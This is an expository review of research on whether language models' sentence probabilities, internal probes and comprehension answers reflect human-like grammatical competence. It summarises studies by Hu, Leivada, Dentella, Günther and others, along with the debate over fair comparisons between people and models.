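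The authors acknowledge two limitations. The models were trained on text in many languages, and in Spanish and other Romance languages the adjective often follows the noun, so "water cold" may have been less unusual for them than for an English speaker. The study also tested each kind of deviation in only one form. Its only word-order error was swapping an adjective and a noun, and other such errors may produce different results.

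The formula from Hu's group accommodates this result, which at first looks like evidence against them. "Cold water" and "water cold" express the same wish, so the difference between them measures how much the error lowers the probability. "Cold laptops" contains no error and so has no such penalty, but hardly anybody has ever wanted to express its message. It will be less probable than "water cold" whenever its message is rarer by a factor greater than K/ε, which was 300 in the moon example. In the study itself, each deviant ending added at least 7.87 bits more than "cold beer" did in every model, which puts the penalty at a factor of over 200. For "cold laptops" to be less probable still, people must express that wish at least a thousand or so times less often than the wish for cold water, which is easy to believe.

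However, nobody measured how probable the messages were except through the models, so this defence would have fitted the opposite result just as well. If "water cold" had received the higher probability, Hu's group could have said that laptops were not strange enough. The study therefore neither supports nor refutes the account. A better test would compare "cold laptops" with "laptops cold", since their messages are equally absurd. The datasets in the later paper from Hu and colleagues include 67,000 similar pairs, built from sentences that make no sense whether or not they are grammatical. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together there too.

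The study does refute the stronger claim that a jump in surprisal between any two similar sentences signals a grammatical error. Leivada and colleagues attribute a similar view to earlier work and say that Hu's group have since softened it. They think the later paper still ties probability too closely to grammar, because the minimal-pair design artificially allows only one thing to go wrong.

But a controlled experiment is supposed to vary one thing and hold the rest constant. Minimal pairs do this to test whether probabilities respond to grammatical errors, and mostly they do. Whether a low probability identifies an error is a separate question. The cut-off analyses and the laptop study indicate that it does not, and neither side now seems to dispute this. The revised title of the laptop study is also closer to this view, with the claim that probabilities "cannot distinguish" possible from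 impossible language changed to "cannot reliably distinguish".

The authors use "possible" to mean allowed by the grammar of the language. The terms come from a wider argument by Chomsky and two co-authors, who wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT cannot tell the possible from the impossible. Leivada and colleagues think this claim also needs qualifying, since all eight models assigned lower probabilities to the deviant sentences. They think these lower probabilities merely reflect word patterns that were rare or absent in the training data, and do not show that the models have learned a rule.

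For "water cold" that explanation is hard to rule out, because a program that only counted which words follow which would also give the phrase a low probability. Errors that depend on distant words are a better test. Futrell compares "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "*The key to the cabinets are rusty". Every neighbouring pair of words in the second sentence is ordinary English, and the error lies between "key" and "are", which have three words between them. GPT-2 nevertheless makes the grammatical sentence about 3.25 times as probable. That is a small margin beside the factor of over 200 for the endings about water and laptops, so the effect of an error on probability evidently varies a great deal from one construction to another. With a margin this small, a slight change in message could easily hide the error.

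### Grammar inside the model

A sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar, so some researchers have looked for grammaticality in the numbers a model computes internally before it produces probabilities. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

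The probe also worked on test sentences that linguists had written, which had much subtler errors. For the larger Gemma-2 model, it reached an AUC of 0.79 on BLiMP, against 0.58 for probability. It did worse than probability on pairs that differed only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", as one would hope of a measure of grammar. The probe was also more accurate than the models' own answers when the team asked them whether sentences were acceptable, which supports Hu and Levy's original complaint about prompting. But the team deliberately used models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, and the smallest could barely do the task, so the comparison is little evidence of how much a chatbot's answers hide.

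A probe for grammaticality might still be detecting only low probability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested this in 25 models by training probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical and failed on new sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some it rose. The probes were not simply responding to nonsense either, since those trained on plausible sentences lost about one point on average when tested on absurd ones.

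Li and Kim conclude that relying on probability alone may underestimate what a model represents, much as Hu and Levy had said of prompting. But even in the five models with the clearest signal, the probes that worked at all were right only about two-thirds of the time on English sentences. A probe also shows only that a researcher can extract the distinction using labelled examples. The model may make little use of it when it writes or answers a question. Li and Kim have not yet connected the distinction to any representation of sentence structure, which is what most linguists mean by knowing a grammar.

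## Do these differences show that language models are not models of human language?

Piantadosi holds that a trained model contains a theory of the language it has learned. A theory of English has to allow English sentences and exclude other strings. Each of the three models in the 2023 study accepted ungrammatical sentences more than half the time. Dentella, Günther and Leivada argue that a system that cannot rule out such sentences does not describe the language, even if it writes fluently. They also object to excusing the models from a test that people pass, because that would make the claim of human-like language unfalsifiable.

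In 2024 the same three authors added two warnings. The first was that a model with human-like competence should do well on a grammar test, but doing well on one test does not show human-like competence, just as a broken clock can show the right time. The second was that a model that outperforms people also differs from them. On this view, GPT-4's high scores in the test by Hu's group are not evidence that it is like people. Günther had held word-vector models to the same standard in 2019.

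This position is demanding because low and very high scores both count against a model, and a score equal to that of humans is not enough. The authors say it would be enough for a model to perform similarly to humans across many tasks, with evidence that it reaches its answers by similar reasoning.

### Competence that a test can hide

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, object that a system can fail a test even if it has the competence being tested. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions, so a failure counts against competence only if the conditions were fair. They also complain that researchers infer incompetence from LLMs' failures but don't infer competence from their successes, whereas psychologists who study people make both inferences.

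They list several things that can spoil a competent model's performance. The task may include an extra demand unrelated to the ability being tested. The model may have to answer at once, like a student doing sums without pen and paper. Or one process in the network may interfere with another. Researchers found that small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) already had a working general method of adding while memorised answers were still causing errors.

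One of their examples is an earlier study that found people better than models at verb agreement in deeply nested sentences. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also cite the dispute over the 2023 study. They regard asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical as an extra demand, which Hu's group removed by measuring probabilities instead. This example is weaker, because ranking two sentences and recognising an error in one are different abilities. The question is an extra demand if the researcher wants to test ranking, but not if the researcher wants to test whether the model can recognise errors.

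Such excuses need not make the claim unfalsifiable, because researchers can remove a suspected demand and see whether the score rises. Hu's group did this with the answer format, and davinci-003 still scored near chance, so the format had not been lowering its score much. Dentella and colleagues can fairly object to excuses that nobody has tested in this way.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticize the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it works differently from people. A model that adds by an unfamiliar but general method can still add. They are right, but this doesn't answer the 2024 warnings, which are about whether the competence is *human-like*. A language model could master English grammar by a method no human uses, which would make it a poor model of how people do it.

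### A test without grammar questions

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) turned to comprehension to avoid the complaint about grammar questions. For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, they wrote 40 short texts with common verbs and no negation, each followed by a yes/no question. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Half the texts involved three people and half involved five.

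Seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, answered every question three times in each of two settings. In one, answers could be any length, and in the other, the instructions were to answer in one word. For comparison, 400 native speakers each answered 20 of the questions three times, in one of the two settings.

As a group, the models did not reliably beat chance, but they differed widely. Bard was below chance, Llama 2 and Falcon were right 66 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 83 per cent of the time. People averaged about 90 per cent and were more consistent. Limiting answers to a single word nearly tripled the models' odds of being right but made no reliable difference to people. So the models' errors do not seem to come from having too little room to reason. The scoring may have contributed to the improvement, though, because in the single-word setting the researchers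 counted only the first relevant part of a reply and ignored any contradiction that followed.

The paper also concludes that the best model, GPT-4, is worse than the best humans, because GPT-4 made some mistakes and 51 of the 400 people made none. By that standard, the other 349 people are also worse than the best humans.

Some errors look unlike human ones. Given the sentence "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Gemini gave no answer as to whether Franck had been read to, partly on the grounds that what John was reading was unknown. Dentella and colleagues infer that the models lack a real understanding of language. This inference goes well beyond what their own warning about single tasks allows, since that warning should apply to failures as much as to successes.

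### May people look back?

Hu and Mahowald, who had signed the 2024 letter, repeated the human part of the study with two others. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) suspected that people had done so well because they could reread the text after seeing the question. According to their 2025 preprint, half of the 120 people they recruited saw the text and question together. The other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared, and their accuracy was 73 per cent. That is below GPT-4's score in the original study but above the 66 per cent scored by Llama 2 and Falcon.

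Hiding the text imposes a memory limit on people that the models do not share, because a model has the whole text available while it produces its answer. A person who can see the text on screen is therefore in a more similar position. In a later experiment on conditionals, Günther and his colleagues again kept the text visible while people typed.

Dentella and colleagues have the better case on equal conditions, but they had also described their questions as an extremely low bar. Rakshit's group point out that readers mostly reread a sentence when they have failed to understand it. If people need to reread to reach 90 per cent, the questions are harder than that description suggests.

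Rakshit and colleagues also point out that people and the weaker models had particular trouble with the same questions, those that invite a reasonable inference beyond the literal text. For example, if Donna was kissed by Molly, was Molly kissed? The expected answer is no, but kissing is often mutual, as Dentella and colleagues acknowledge. Rakshit and colleagues add that Llama 2 had near-perfect accuracy when they used its probabilities instead of its written answers, so the choice of measure changes the result here, as it does with grammar.

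### Comparing like with like

In a 2026 conference talk, Günther drew a rule from these disputes. A comparison between people and LLMs must align the independent variables (what the researchers vary, such as the sentences), the dependent variables (what they measure) and the testing conditions. None of the main comparisons so far meets it completely:

| Comparison | Material | Measure | Conditions |
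| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar questions, 2023 | Same sentences | People pressed one of two keys, models wrote freely | Each person judged one phenomenon, each model all eight |
| Probabilities, 2024 letter | Single sentences for people, pairs for models | Judgments against probabilities | Only people had a question to answer |
| Comprehension, 2024 | Same questions, but half the set for each person | Yes/no answers, with lenient scoring for models | Both had access to the text |
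| Comprehension with hidden text | Same questions | One-word answers | Only models had access to the text |

The 2024 comprehension study comes closest. The rule is a good safeguard, but it cannot settle every case because the same procedure can make different demands on a person and a model, as Millière and Rathkopf argued about grammar questions.

The group's own study of o3-mini-high breaks the rule most plainly, because it tested no people. Murphy and colleagues first asked the model about "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" can also mean "follow" (dogs that dogs follow, follow dogs). The model handled this famous example. But when the researchers replaced "dog" with an invented word, "glart", it accepted versions with one or even three extra "glarts" at the end. The test is clever because someone who has learned a rule should be able to apply it to a new word. When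 asked for a sentence that breaks a rule, the model offered "Who did who see?", which the researchers consider grammatical.

They say that people can easily produce an ungrammatical sentence, which is plausible, but many people might struggle with the glarts. Leivada, Dentella and Günther had criticised Hu's group for calling models human-like without human data, and the same objection applies here. The paper nevertheless concludes that deep learning has hit a wall in compositionality, the building of a sentence's meaning from its parts. It also predicts that more computing power will not readily overcome this limit, but a few dozen prompts to one small model cannot support that prediction.

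Researchers can also compare people and models without matching every condition. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) showed people sentences one word at a time, with each word displayed for 400 milliseconds, and then gave them five seconds to answer a question. It compared accuracy on difficult structures with accuracy on simpler sentences, for both people and models. The published version (2026) reports that difficult structures lowered accuracy for both, except in the weakest models, which did badly on everything, and the strongest, which did well on everything, so a model can become less human-like on this measure as it improves.

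One likely reason is that LLMs retain the preceding words far better than people do. Oh and Linzen (2026) discuss ways of making LLMs more human-like and argue that measuring progress will require new experiments with people.

### Three preprints from 2026

Günther co-authored three preprints that bear on the question. In the first, *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models and 313 people on conditionals in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. When Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it, most people conclude that he got nothing, although her statement doesn't strictly imply this. By contrast, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" suggests that the pizza is there whether he is hungry or not.

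People drew the first inference about 88 per cent of the time and the second 57 per cent. The models matched people on control questions but did much worse where the expected answer depended on such an inference. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the strict logic of "if". Eight others read every "if" as "only if", so they gave the expected answer about the lawn but the wrong one about the pizza.

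This strengthens the claim that models differ from people, but weakens the suggestion that they are incompetent. A model that does not conclude that Paul got nothing is reasoning correctly, even though most listeners would draw that conclusion. It is also odd to measure accuracy against an answer that only 57 per cent of people give.

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, adapted the 40 comprehension questions into 11 more languages and gave them to GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and to 40 native speakers of each language. People were more accurate in 34 of the 36 comparisons. There was no reliable difference for GPT-4o in Spanish or DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. Human accuracy was between 94 and 98 per cent in every language, while GPT-4o's ranged from 94 per cent in Spanish to 59 per cent in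 Japanese, and was 82 per cent in English.

The accuracy gap therefore extends well beyond English, but the earlier finding of unstable answers is less well supported. Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven. Each model also repeated its own mistakes, which suggests a wrong rule or a misleading cue more than guessing.

The third preprint matters most to the argument. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), including Dentella and Leivada, assembled transcripts of experiments in which about 208,000 people gave nearly 26 million responses. For each response, the researchers measured the probability a model assigned to it, given everything the participant had seen and done so far. In one experiment, people had to decide whether words were real, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A good model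 of people should assign some probability to mistakes like that.

Models that had only learned to predict text fitted human behaviour better than versions given further training to follow instructions, reason or process images. The average drop in fit was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but it was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. The drop was also larger in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the drop from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. The further-trained models' more predictable answers cannot alone explain the drop, because these models were also less accurate at picking the response that people gave.

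All three models in the 2023 study and the chatbots in the later tests had received further training after learning to predict text. Some of their differences from people may therefore come from being turned into assistants rather than from learning language by predicting text. This weakens the conclusion about language models in general, although nobody has shown how much of the 2023 result it explains. Further training does not always make a model less like people. Centaur, a language model trained further on people's responses in psychology experiments, became better at predicting human behaviour, including in new tasks.

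### A theory, a model or a subject

Dentella and colleagues also have an argument that does not depend on test scores. Because neural networks can approximate practically any mathematical function, they argue, a network that fits human language explains no more about it than a flexible enough curve explains the points it passes through. But the same paper suggests that the models fail because they lack an operator for combining grammar and meaning. If networks are that flexible, they should also be able to approximate what such an operator does. The failure would then be better evidence about the data and training than about what networks can do.

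Futrell and Mahowald, in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, compare the flexibility argument to a complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers could use to fit almost any planetary path. They reject its conclusion that LLMs are uninformative. As recently as 2015, linguists claimed that statistical methods, at least those without built-in grammatical structure, could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "*How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Models trained on text have since shown signs of learning verb agreement, clauses within clauses, and the link between a question word and the distant part of the sentence it relates to.

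If a language model learns something that supposedly can't be learned from statistics, it refutes that claim, even if the model doesn't resemble a person. Whether children learn the same way is a separate question. Futrell and Mahowald accept that LLMs are not a complete theory of language, and add that nobody has one.

Müller rejects the idea that language models are theories, because a theory consists of statements that describe and explain some part of reality. A perfect replica of a human brain would pass every test in this dispute, but Müller would call it a "masterpiece of engineering" from which linguists would learn nothing until they studied it. On this view, poor test scores are not what disqualifies LLMs as theories of language, since they would not be theories even with perfect scores.

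He does see a use for LLMs as experimental subjects that never tire and can be trained on any text. Researchers can, for instance, remove related phrases from the training text and see whether a model still learns an unusual pattern such as "a beautiful five days". No one could control a child's experience of language so completely. But because LLMs differ from people, Müller wants any theory from such experiments checked against human behaviour.
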